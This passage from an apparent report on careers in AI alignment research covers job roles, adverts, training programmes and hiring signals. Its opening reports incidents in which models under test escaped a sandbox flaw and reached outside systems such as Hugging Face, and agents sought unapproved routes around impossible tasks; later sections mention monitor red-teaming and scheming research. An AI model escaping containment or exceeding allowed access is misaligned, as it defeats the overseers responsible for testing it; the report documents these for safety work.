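Other checks would not have revealed the open connection, but they could have reduced the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other routes. Testers should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. The incidents also suggest comparing fictional company names with real ones and testing the stop command.

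None of this would stop a model that finds a new flaw in the sandbox itself, the sealed environment where it runs. OpenAI's models found such a flaw in an incident disclosed on July 21, and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to have the model attempt an escape under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI's offline training environment also uses several barriers.

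Cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic, since a real attacker would have it, and may make the model appear less capable. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its incident. It resumed most testing around October 1 with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

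### The skills behind the tests

Tests of a model's abilities depend most on security engineering, including knowledge of containers (packages that give a program its own files and network settings) and how traffic leaves them. An engineer who can start a container but can't trace its connections could easily repeat the 2026 fault. Tests of a model's conduct depend more on scenario and prompt design, and a good tester notices when a character in a scenario, such as an accountant, writes like a chatbot.

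Statistics matters in all three jobs, and a small difference in test results can be important. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a genuine obstacle. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. A larger test might have shown the difference clearly, but only if its scenarios resembled the ones that later caused trouble.

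Red-teamers also need to understand responsible disclosure, which means privately telling the people who can fix a problem before publishing details that could help an attacker. Anthropic started its review on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on July 27, then published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

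Because the first search was quick, it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a wider search, filtering roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. Interpretability teams do the same kind of large-scale data work.

The last skill is writing a clear report, which should separate what the model did, what it wrote about its reasons, and what the tester infers. In its July account, Anthropic stated that Claude believed it was in a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

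## Which roles need which skills

Five kinds of job cover most of this work. Research engineers build and run experiments, and research scientists choose and interpret them. Software and infrastructure engineers keep the shared systems working, security engineers control what people and models can access, and research managers manage projects and teams. Job titles rarely follow these divisions, so applicants have to read the duties in each job posting.

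### Job titles

Anthropic combines engineer and scientist in the title of its alignment job, and looks for people who could describe themselves as both. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, a job making AI agents safe and secure, also combines the two, but OpenAI describes the people it wants only as research engineers. In March 2026, METR (2026) merged its openings for research engineers, research scientists and research stream leaders into one job called "Member of Technical Staff". Redwood Research's *Member of Technical Staff* and Goodfire's *Field Team* use the same title. The work is hard to infer from this title, since METR was mainly hiring people to run and improve its evaluations, while Redwood's staff also analyse threats and possible countermeasures.

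Piskala (2026) argues in *The AI Roles Continuum* that large models have removed the clear line between research and engineering. The paper places research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists and machine-learning engineers on a spectrum from inventing methods to putting them into products. In one of its examples, a model trains too slowly because the machines training it spend too long exchanging results. An engineer can make the exchange faster, or change the learning algorithm so that the machines update the model less often and correct for the difference. Someone who knows only computer systems or only machine learning will probably miss one of these solutions.

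Piskala's evidence is mostly job descriptions and companies' accounts of themselves. Anthropic, for instance, reports that engineers are authors on all its papers, often first authors. That is good evidence that engineers get credit there, but Anthropic is recruiting engineers and so has a reason to mention it.

The two jobs still differ in what applicants have to be good at. UK AISI's job advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a team that studies whether tests and monitoring of models remain reliable, lists separate requirements for each. Scientists must write concise research proposals, find holes in safety claims and have good research taste, the ability to choose questions and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort. Engineers must write production-quality Python and have experience building systems that support research. UK AISI accepts applicants anywhere between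 the two and asks which role they lean towards.

Anthropic also advertises separately for interpretability scientists and engineers, whose duties differ. The engineering projects include spreading a training run over many GPUs and making experiments quick to launch. Piskala notes that scientists sometimes have higher rank or pay than engineers, but both of these adverts offer $315,000 to $560,000 and set the same education requirement.

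### A normal week in each role

The weeks below are reconstructions from advertised duties.

A research engineer might take a colleague's experiment that works for ten runs and make it work for ten thousand. This could involve moving it onto a cluster of machines, finding out why 3% of the runs fail, and turning the fix into a tool for the next experiment. UK AISI requires strong Python, experience with language models at scale, and an understanding of what research scientists need. Open-source contributions and work on models with 100 billion parameters or more are useful but not required. DeepMind sets a higher bar for its *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* role, where the minimum qualifications include five years of engineering experience and experience in a frontier AI research environment. Taken literally, the second requirement rules out most people from outside the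 industry.

Research engineers can fail by producing a wrong number that nobody notices, or by building too much. Six weeks of work on a general platform are wasted if the team drops the idea after the pilot. METR wants people who can balance quick prototypes with systems that others can maintain, which largely means judging which experiments the team will continue.

Research scientists spend more of their time choosing experiments and explaining results. At UK AISI they follow the literature, design experiments, analyse the results and write them up, and they may review a developer's argument that its model is safe. Experience with interpretability and familiarity with the alignment literature are useful extras there. Anthropic wants interpretability scientists who like to write up their results "even when they're null". Apollo Research's *Research Scientist (Control)* role is more hands-on.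 The scientist collects examples of coding agents failing, writes monitoring prompts for particular failures, tests whether the monitor catches them, and revises it.

A scientist can waste months on a question whose answer wouldn't change anyone's plans. Overstating a result is worse, because other people may rely on it. For example, if a scientist tests a monitor on only 30 attacks and reports that it catches everything, a company might remove its other safeguards.

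Infrastructure engineers need the least knowledge of alignment. METR's Cloud Evals Infrastructure Engineer keeps many thousands of containers running at once, adjusts the network for new experiments, sets up accounts for new staff and answers their requests for technical help. METR requires at least eight years of professional work with cloud infrastructure, along with Python and Linux administration. Familiarity with AI safety is only "nice to have". The job pays between $285,548 and $428,581, while METR's research staff have the same minimum salary but a maximum of $503,116. Apollo Research says its internal tools have dramatically accelerated its evaluation work, although the software engineers who build them are less publicly visible than its researchers.

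People notice infrastructure failures quickly because everyone's experiments stop, but waste is easier to miss. At 10 cents an hour each, 5,000 containers left running by mistake over a 60-hour weekend would cost $30,000.

In a normal week, a security engineer might review who can access an unreleased model, investigate an odd login and check that a test network is isolated. METR's *Security Engineer* handles cloud permissions, staff identities, security logs and laptop protection. Other security jobs are closer to research. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* role is part of its new practice of placing researchers inside frontier labs to investigate incidents and stress-test how the labs monitor their own agents. UK AISI's *Control Red Team*, which attacks monitors to find their weaknesses, lists experience attacking applications built on language models as highly desirable.

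The open network connection in the 2026 capture-the-flag tests is one kind of failure in this job. An engineer can also fail by making the rules so strict that researchers copy data onto their own laptops to do their work.

Research managers hold meetings, plan projects and unblock other people's work. One of the profiles FAR.AI accepts for its *Senior Research Engineer* role is similar: someone who has designed large software systems, can chair a small team's regular meetings and can turn a research vision into a detailed plan for three to six months. Ryan Kidd leads MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. On the podcast *Into AI Safety*, he describes people in such roles as jacks of all trades who can read and understand papers but whose daily work is less technical than a researcher's. Skills in communication, strategy and operations also help.

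Managers fail when a project drags on for months because nobody stops it, or when every decision has to wait for them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd recalls that one person on Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18 direct reports. Meeting each of them for half an hour a week would take nine hours, not counting time to read their work.

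People who can lead research are expensive to hire. Goodfire's *Research Lead, Training* (2026) offered $400,000 to $600,000, while Goodfire's *Research Engineer* (2025) had offered $180,000 to $350,000 eleven months earlier. Some of the difference may come from rising pay across the industry.

### What employers ask for

The next table covers a small, hand-picked sample of 12 adverts from eight employers for jobs in alignment research or close to it. Eleven are from 2026, and the Goodfire advert, from August 2025, is included for comparison. The dates are posting or closing dates where known, and otherwise the month in which the advert was online.

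- **R (required):** the employer lists the skill under a heading such as "requirements", "essential" or "minimum qualifications". Anthropic's "you may be a good fit if you" also counts.
- **P (preferred):** the heading is something like "nice to have", "highly desirable", "useful signal" or "strong candidates may also".
- **A (alternative):** the skill is one of several strengths, and a candidate needs only one or some of them.
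- **D (duties):** the skill appears only in the description of the work.

A blank means there is no clear evidence either way. Blanks are least informative for OpenAI and for METR's security engineer, because the coding there is based on a short description and a list of tools.

| Role | Employer and date | Python, software design | Machine-learning training | Distributed systems | Statistics | Security | Alignment literature | Writing | Research taste |
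|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | UK AISI, June 2026 | R | P | P | | | | | |
| Research engineer | DeepMind, April 2026 | R | | | | | | | |
| Research engineer | Goodfire, August 2025 | R | | R | | | | | |
| Research scientist | UK AISI, June 2026 | R | P | | D | | P | R | R |
| Research scientist | Apollo Research, June 2026 | R | | | R | | | | |
| Engineer or scientist | Anthropic, January 2026 | R | P | P | | | R | P | |
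| Engineer or scientist | UK AISI, September 2026 | R | P | P | P | P | P | P | P |
| Engineer or scientist | METR, March 2026 | R | | | | | | | |
| Engineer or scientist | Redwood Research, May 2026 | R | R | R | | | | R | |
| Engineer or scientist | Apollo Research, February 2026 | A | A | | A | | A | | A |
| Engineer or scientist | OpenAI, June 2026 | | | | | D | | | |
| Infrastructure engineer | METR, March 2026 | R | | R | | P | P | | |
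| Security engineer | METR, August 2026 | | | D | | D | | | |
| Research manager | Into AI Safety, an interview | | | | | | R | P | |

Some cells in the table are judgement calls. Engineers can meet one of UK AISI's requirements by training, deploying or testing language models, so the table doesn't mark training as required there. Redwood's general requirement for machine learning counts as requiring training because Redwood runs experiments on its own hardware. Its requirement for communication skills counts as writing. The last row, for research managers, is based on Kidd's description because none of the 12 adverts is for that role.

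Employers require software skills in 10 of the 13 rows that come from adverts, and no other skill in more than three. That fits Jones's 2021 view that strong software engineering was the one firm technical requirement. Apollo Research is more flexible for its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* role. It doesn't expect anyone to have every strength it lists, so a candidate could be excellent at mathematical modelling and less experienced with software. But it adds that strong software skills correlate highly with effective work, even now that AI agents write code.

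The low count for statistics is more surprising, given how easily a team can misread 680 runs of 20 tasks. Perhaps employers test for it in interviews, assume that anyone with research experience has it, or undervalue it. It's impossible to tell which from the adverts. Research taste is also rare in the table, but asking for it would screen out few applicants because almost everybody thinks they have it.

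UK AISI requires both its research engineers and its research scientists to be able to direct AI agents and check the quality of the agents' work. This requirement is newer and is not one of the eight skills.

Job adverts show what employers ask for, which may differ from who they hire. Anthropic tells applicants they don't need all the skills for the job, and UK AISI and METR encourage people to apply even if they seem a poor match. But an employer with hundreds of good applicants can still choose those with every preferred skill, so it would be unwise to treat the P column entries as optional for a popular job.

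### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

In early 2024, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews for MATS, asking senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others what kinds of people they needed. The interviewees were anonymous, and the study summarises their preferences without counting how many people held each one.

The study sorts researchers into three profiles. Iterators experiment quickly, learn from each result and know what they will run next when computers are free. Connectors, such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who helped to develop AI control, link theory to experiment and often open new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at managing people, coordinating projects and communicating. Few people fit one profile exactly, and experienced researchers tend to learn skills from the other profiles.

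| Type of organisation | Preference in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators over amplifiers |
| Groups with fewer than 10 full-time equivalent staff | Iterators over machine-learning engineers |
| Groups with 10 to 30 | Amplifiers over iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators over connectors |

Safety teams at frontier labs had a long backlog of experiments and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new ones. Universities also wanted iterators most, but valued connectors more than the labs or small groups did.

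Most small groups had formed around one connector's ideas, so they had little use for a second connector. They were also short of money, and the founders could usually manage the team themselves. Such groups preferred iterators to pure machine-learning engineers, probably because an engineer who needs detailed instructions takes up the founder's time, though the study doesn't give a reason. Suppose a founder can specify two experiments a week and employs four engineers who can each complete one. The group completes two, which leaves two engineers' time unused. Four iterators who design their own follow-up experiments could complete four.

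Groups developed a strong need for amplifiers at around 20 people. Some interviewees found that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. These interviewees preferred to hire good collaborators with some knowledge of AI safety, since the existing leaders could supply the vision.

Small groups did not necessarily want weaker engineers. Most iterators had already proved themselves elsewhere, often as productive engineers, and almost every role at a frontier lab required very good software skills. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution described iterators as essentially machine-learning engineers, Kidd corrected this to "scientists and engineers".

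A commenter writing from the perspective of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with the study's account of the labs. They said the team considered managers its most important hires at the time. They also thought research engineers mattered more than the study suggested, because one of the team's main papers would have been impossible without them. The study's lead author, yams, replied that each manager allows an employer to take on 5 to 10 more iterators, so employers need fewer managers even when each is very valuable. By this estimate, 10 new teams would need 10 to 20 amplifiers and 50 to 100 iterators. The study's rankings therefore partly reflect how many people employers want, and an organisation with no managers might gain most from hiring one.

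A more basic objection is that existing employers may want the wrong people. One reader compared asking organisations how many connectors they need with asking a company how many chief executives it wants. In the LessWrong discussion of *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, critics argued that the study confused current job openings with what it would take to solve alignment. Kidd replied that the study was meant to describe jobs and funding, and MATS changed the title. The critics were right about the title. Their point matters most to anyone who shares Soares's doubts about experiments on current models, because if the field is working on the wrong problems, its employers' preferences are a poor guide to what it needs.

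These terms are still in use. In *Redwood Research*, a page for applicants who want to work with Redwood's mentors, MATS asks for "fast empirical iterators" and strategists. MATS held 23 further interviews in late 2025, and in January 2026 Kidd still described iterators as the people most organisations wanted to hire, but predicted that demand for amplifiers would probably overtake demand for iterators within a year or two.

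### Doctorates and publications

Piskala reports that research scientist jobs across the AI industry usually require a doctorate and a strong publication record, while research engineer jobs typically don't require a doctorate. The alignment adverts are less strict, even for scientists. UK AISI's list of requirements for research scientists doesn't include a degree. Its Control Red Team welcomes a first-author conference paper or a computer science degree as evidence of skill, but requires neither and doesn't accept either as a substitute for the skills it lists. For its work on scheming, where a model hides its misalignment, Apollo welcomes self-taught candidates and doesn't require a formal background or industry experience.

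Anthropic says in its alignment advert that candidates need no formal education credentials. It requires at least a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience", so experience can replace the degree. DeepMind also accepts practical experience in place of a bachelor's degree.

Employers want proof of ability. UK AISI's transparency team requires a record of relevant, high-quality work, which can be papers, blog posts or other public contributions. For its alignment job, Anthropic looks for some experience contributing to empirical AI research and considers having written papers an advantage.

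Counting papers is a crude way to judge that record. yams and colleagues suggested that, of two researchers who have spent equally long in academia, the one with substantially more papers of similar quality is the better iterator. A reader objected that one good paper can take ten times as much work as another, and that some researchers are skilled mainly at getting their names on papers. Good work that produces a null result may also never become a paper. Kidd accepted the criticism and said that MATS tries not to rely too heavily on publication counts.

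Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people who join MATS with previous research experience do much better on average, and he thinks many people should stay in academia and get a doctorate. People who are good at research are also more likely to start and finish a doctorate, so this doesn't show that the doctorate causes the success. Kidd thinks applicants need some output with their name on it, enough technical skill for the job and references from people whom employers trust. Both a doctorate and other research work can provide all three.

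The adverts can't show how much a doctorate improves someone's chances. Suppose 200 people with doctorates and 800 without apply for ten places, and the employer hires six with doctorates and four without. The employer could truthfully say that it doesn't require a doctorate, even though it hired 3% of the applicants with one and 0.5% of those without. We can't tell whether real employers hire like this without figures on both applicants and hires. Even if they do, the doctorate might not be the reason, because the applicants with doctorates might also have more research experience.

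The evidence is fairly clear that engineering roles don't need a doctorate. METR's infrastructure job requires eight years of cloud experience and no degree, and a software engineer with that experience would gain little from several more years at university. The choice is harder for a research scientist. Someone who already has good experiments to show can reasonably apply without a doctorate, but someone who has never chosen and finished a research project needs to get that experience somewhere.

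## How people learn the work and how employers test them

A newcomer's route into this work depends on what they already know. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* describes two common starting points. Software engineers usually pick up the techniques for working with language models quickly but have little research experience. Physicists, mathematicians and other scientists have done research but have written little code. Machine-learning graduates with several publications have both skills, and the guide advises them to apply directly for jobs or the most selective fellowships.

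Security specialists have some routes of their own. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a bootcamp in AI security and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Anthropic's fellowship also has a separate security track, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

A software engineer who follows the roadmap would start with a BlueDot course that gives an overview of the field in about a week, then move on to a technical bootcamp, a part-time online research project and a full-time fellowship. According to the guide, a career change typically takes a year or more. Engineers who can't leave a job or family have fewer options. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes one option for them, a 14-week part-time course.

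### The training programmes

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week bootcamp in London. Its course in May and June 2026 began with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and tests for language models, and finished with a week of projects. They mostly programmed in pairs, and on one day they built a version of GPT-2 from scratch.

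The course had 571 applicants, about 50% more than the previous one, and they took a coding test and an interview. Only 27 people started the course, and 26 finished. On average, participants' self-rated skill rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing language models. They estimated that learning all the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. Some wanted more guidance on baselines and statistical significance, and few alignment job adverts require statistics.

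Earlier courses drew mainly mid-career software engineers. This time only four participants had more than a year of professional software experience, while twelve had a doctorate or were working on one. In a survey on the last day, six said they had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of those applications had come about through the course. The last day is too early to measure much, but the survey gives no evidence yet that the course got anyone a job.

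MATS is more like an apprenticeship. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, and some stay on for another six months or more. For winter 2027, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Those on technical tracks also get up to $16,000 a month for computing.

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentors propose empirical research questions and fellows work on one for four months. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Applicants don't need a doctorate, previous papers or machine-learning experience. The main technical requirement is strong Python.

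| Programme | Length | Selectivity | Latest outcome figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 5 weeks | 27 starters from 571 applications (4.7%) | 6 of 26 had jobs in AI safety, all arranged beforehand |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | About 3 months, part-time and online | About 20% of people who applied to 3–5 projects | |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | About 120 offers from 2,200 applicants (5.5%) | 80% of alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
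| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2025 | 4 months | 32 fellows from over 2,000 applications (at most 1.6%) | Over 35% of all past fellows joined Anthropic |

All the outcome figures come from the programmes themselves. LASR Labs and Astra are similar to MATS. LASR Labs runs 13-week team projects in London, and Astra is a five-month fellowship in Berkeley. Full-time fellowships accept an estimated 3% to 10% of applicants, according to the roadmap.

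### What the placement figures mean

MATS originally gave the 80% figure for people who had graduated before 2025, but dropped that condition in a later appeal for applicants, which referred to "about 80% of alumni". The condition matters because recent graduates have had less time to find a job.

A larger problem is that MATS chooses people who would have had good prospects anyway. If 60% of its fellows would have found work in the field without it, the programme raised that share by only 20 percentage points, to 80%. MATS could estimate its effect by comparing fellows with the 63 or so people on its summer 2026 waiting list, who nearly got in. That comparison would still overstate the effect somewhat, because mentors had ranked the fellows higher.

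Anthropic's 35% figure partly reflects its own hiring decisions, since the company selects the fellows and then decides which to employ. It tells applicants that it doesn't guarantee full-time offers. The figure also leaves out fellows who went to work on safety elsewhere.

In a survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 people said the programme had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that it had given them a reference from their mentor. The last three benefits have as much to do with getting hired as with doing the work. The survey had 123 responses, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

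### The shortage of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Most interviews were about technical work and a few about governance. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

The interviewees' main difficulty was a lack of senior people to supervise newcomers. A group with six senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors has room for 18 juniors, however many people apply. Money doesn't solve this quickly, because a group that grows too fast overwhelms the people who train its new staff. Employers therefore become extremely selective and look for people who can work almost independently from the start.

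This challenges the view that Jones made popular in 2021. If the main shortage is of supervisors, another thousand trained programmers would mostly add to the number of applicants waiting, while one more senior researcher would let a group fill several posts from applications it already has. MATS has the same constraint. According to its *Summer 2026*, the programme had 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so doubling its size would mean finding about 100 more mentors.

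The number of applications overstates the competition for places, because people commonly apply to several programmes. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a former applicant lists seven fellowships they applied to in one round. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, with 40 places each. Each programme accepts 4% of its applicants, but 200 of the 1,000 people, or 20%, get a place. Many applicants also fall well short of what mentors want. In summer 2026, about 600 people reached MATS's final stage, and mentors almost never chose anyone from the bottom deciles of that group.

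The two accounts are partly compatible, because engineers as good as the ones Jones wanted need little supervision. Some large organisations had supervisors to spare but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits. The interviews can't show how common each shortage is, because MATS doesn't report how many interviewees described it. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, since it exists to supply mentored researchers.

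The interviewees described two tracks at frontier labs. Researchers test new safety ideas, and production engineers build the successful ones into models that customers use. A production engineer might have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't practise this because they don't have access to the labs' systems. The labs mostly fill production jobs with engineers they already employ, so fellows from outside have a better chance on the research track.

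The skills that employers found lacking were hard to learn alone. Employers wanted people who could find their way around a large production codebase, understand existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate with other teams, and judge how carefully to write code based on how long it would be used. Interviewees still saw a need for bootcamp-style training in machine learning, but found research taste the hardest quality to develop. For governance jobs, the main gap was experience of how government works.

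Interviewees had several ideas for improving the supply:

- **Shorter work trials.** Some wanted four-week trials purely to identify good people, and estimated that programmes could screen four to five times as many candidates this way.
- **Structured mentor references.** Mentors would rate each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, among other things, on a standard form.
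- **Practice in shared codebases.** Fellows would submit changes to a large existing project and deal with other people's code, as they would in a job.

The gain from shorter trials may be smaller than some interviewees hoped. If a mentor spends an hour a week on each person, a 12-week fellowship takes 12 hours per person and a four-week trial takes four, so the same mentor could screen three times as many people. Screening four or five times as many would mean supervising each of them less. Other interviewees wanted longer observation, because three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close guidance. A four-week trial would be worse at that, though it might be enough to test whether someone can work in a particular codebase.

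### More than a thousand engineers at consultancies

Employers could avoid the queue by hiring experienced engineers from outside the field. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) assume that access to technical talent is the bottleneck in AI safety. In *How much technical talent is there?*, they estimated how many people at consulting companies have the right skills.

The researchers screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting, which together had about 3.27 million employees. They looked for people who could, for example, train a model like GPT-2 from scratch, build a method from its written description and find out why a training run had gone wrong. They searched LinkedIn profiles for keywords and, at companies that weren't too large, had three language models assess individual profiles. They estimated that there were 1,121 such people, with an 80%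 interval from 252 to 3,165.

That is about one employee in 2,900. The estimate is fragile because skilled people are so rare that false matches can easily outnumber them. On 585 hand-rated profiles, the combined method found 79% of the skilled people and wrongly accepted 7.4% of the others. Used as a simple yes-or-no filter on 3.27 million employees, the method would produce about 240,000 false matches. The researchers avoided this by including assumptions about how common skilled people are. For companies with more than 10,000 staff, they assumed an average of one in 1,000 before looking at any profiles.

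Those assumptions explain why the study estimated that only nine of Anthropic's 2,000 employees were machine-learning researchers, a figure Schons and colleagues call implausibly low. They had no assessments of individual profiles for Anthropic, so they used keyword counts and an assumption suited to consultancies, that 1% of employees at a company of Anthropic's size are machine-learning researchers. That would be about 20 people, but they also halved all estimates based only on keywords. The assumption and the halving alone would give about ten people, so the profiles had hardly any influence on the estimate.

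The assumptions should fit consultancies better, but the wide interval around the total is still warranted. The 76 companies with 100 to 999 employees had an estimated 398 skilled people, almost as many as the 401 at the 20 largest companies. The estimate for the largest companies had a much wider range, from 57 to 1,474. A funder who wants to hire a team would therefore do better to start with the medium-sized companies.

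### A three-day trial

The researchers also tested some companies directly with a task on unlearning, which means changing a model so that it no longer has particular information. Each company had three days and the equivalent of two full-time workers to extend an existing unlearning method, called RMU, so that it removed the information one portion at a time. They had to fit their code into an existing research codebase, send daily updates and write a final report. The trial therefore tested several of the skills that MATS's interviewees found lacking.

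Two machine-learning researchers marked each entry from 0 to 3 on several measures. Technical correctness counted for 40%, experimental rigour and reproducibility for 25%, and code quality and communication for 15% each, with up to 10% extra for innovation. Companies needed more than 70% for a recommendation and 50% to 70% for a conditional one. A team with full marks for correctness could still miss a full recommendation because of weak experiments. For example, if it got 1 for rigour and 2 each for code quality and communication, and marks convert proportionally, it would score 40 + 8.3 + 10 + 10 = 68.3%.

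Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, of which 20 applied and eight did the trial. Three scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. If the conditional recommendations count as successes, five out of eight is consistent with a true success rate from about 31% to 86%. The rate for consultancies in general is probably lower, since these eight had passed a review of their applications. More than half of the companies approached were not among the 403 companies in the estimate.

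Two companies did the trial for free and the others charged $45 to $350 an hour. At eight hours a day, the others' trials cost $2,160 to $16,800 each, which is cheap compared with employing the wrong person for a year.

However, even the most competent companies wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the work should achieve and take responsibility for its direction. If each vision holder could direct five consultants, employing all 1,121 would take about 224 vision holders. The study makes a good case that capable engineers exist outside the field, but what happened with the companies fits the supervisor shortage better than the study's own premise.

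### What each hiring signal measures

Employers who can't supervise many people have a strong reason to avoid hiring mistakes. Each of the usual signals misses some good candidates.

| Signal | What it measures | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Code samples | Ability to build something or improve an existing project | Engineers whose best code belongs to their employer |
| Timed tests | Solving a defined problem quickly | Careful but slow workers, people whose test software fails |
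| Publications | Finishing research and explaining it | Engineers in industry, people whose good experiments found nothing |
| Work trials | Doing the job with the team | People who can't take leave from another job |
| References | Behaviour over months | People whom nobody in the field has worked with |

Jones's question about adding a feature to a major library was an informal version of a code sample. Employers now also have to find out how much of a sample the applicant's coding agent wrote.

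The evidence on timed tests is better because MATS keeps applicants' scores and later asks mentors to rate the fellows it admits. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three cohorts that took CodeSignal, a timed programming test. In randomly chosen pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

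MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because nobody rated the people MATS rejected. Suppose applicants get marks out of 10 for coding and for research, both matter equally to success, and everyone admitted has a total of about 15. A fellow with 6 for coding and 9 for research then does as well as one with 9 for coding and 6 for research, so coding marks don't predict which fellows succeed, even though coding accounts for half of success. The results are a good reason not to rank finalists by the test, but it may still screen out people who can't program.

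Other information from applications predicted mentors' ratings only modestly. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, test scores, education, experience and, in later cohorts, reviewers' marks together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. Each analysis covered fewer than 70 fellows, so these figures may be too high.

Longer tests are closer to the job. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly gave some MATS applicants a five-hour take-home research-engineering task, which 87 completed. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between their results and MATS's overall score, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed several stages, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The two scores may also measure different things, since half of MATS's score was for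 research skills and only 10.5% was for general software engineering.

Take-home tests have helped some people with little on their résumé. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a test for Anthropic's performance engineers, who make programs run faster on AI chips. More than 1,000 candidates took it, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree. After Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within the two-hour limit, Hume replaced the task with puzzles that use a tiny, unfamiliar set of instructions. He regrets that the new test looks less like real work.

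MATS has also changed its tests. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a successful applicant for autumn 2026 describes a coding test that provided an AI assistant and focused on writing checks for a language model's output. In a separate test of research taste, applicants had to propose explanations for an imaginary result and decide what to investigate first. The applicant did poorly on the coding test and had no machine-learning experience on their résumé, but had written three papers in other fields. Eight of the nine research groups they applied to rejected them. They spent 35 to 40 hours on the process, mostly on essays.

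Publications are useful evidence that someone can finish a project. The roadmap suggests, based on anecdotes, that the typical person accepted by a full-time fellowship has at least one first-author paper at a leading conference or an equivalent achievement. That standard favours academics over engineers from companies that don't publish. MATS (2026) considers publication record the most consistent signal in its data, but no single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts it analysed.

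Employers in the MATS interviews put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, followed by a reference from a colleague they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because professors praise nearly all their students. In one cohort of 86 fellows, MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that people with a referee from an AI safety organisation later received mentor ratings about a third of a point higher, out of 10. Once MATS took its reviewers' scores into account, knowing the type of referee did not improve predictions of those ratings.

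Structured references might make it easier to compare people, but separate ratings may not measure separate skills. MATS mentors already score fellows separately on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, yet a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in those scores. A form with separate boxes for speed and research taste may therefore mostly record how much the mentor liked working with someone. Asking for a specific example in each box could help.

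Selection can also favour people with free time. People with full-time jobs are likely to struggle most when several programmes each allow one week for a second round. The former applicant to seven fellowships describes deadlines that fell on the same weekend, and monitoring software that cancelled a timed test without explanation. The application stayed in consideration only because the applicant had separately recorded the screen. The applicant proposes that programmes write detailed references for strong candidates they can't accept, so that the next programme doesn't have to assess them from the beginning. That would also save senior researchers some reviewing time.

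## How demand for these engineers has changed

MATS turned away about 95% of its applicants for summer 2026, while METR was struggling to find people to hire. This is possible because METR wants experienced staff, and many MATS applicants still need a supervisor. An employer has a shortage when it wants more people of a particular kind than it can hire at the pay it offers. Claims about a shortage in alignment research usually rest on one of four measures, none of which is enough on its own to prove a shortage.

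| Measure | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People employed | How fast the field has grown | Headcount rises when employers want more people, but also when more people become available |
| Vacancies | How many posts employers advertise | A growing employer that hires easily also has vacancies |
| Pay | How hard employers compete for the same people | Pay can rise because a job has become more senior |
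| Need as employers describe it | What work goes undone | Employers lose little by exaggerating |

Vacancies are especially easy to misread, because their number depends on how long each one stays open:

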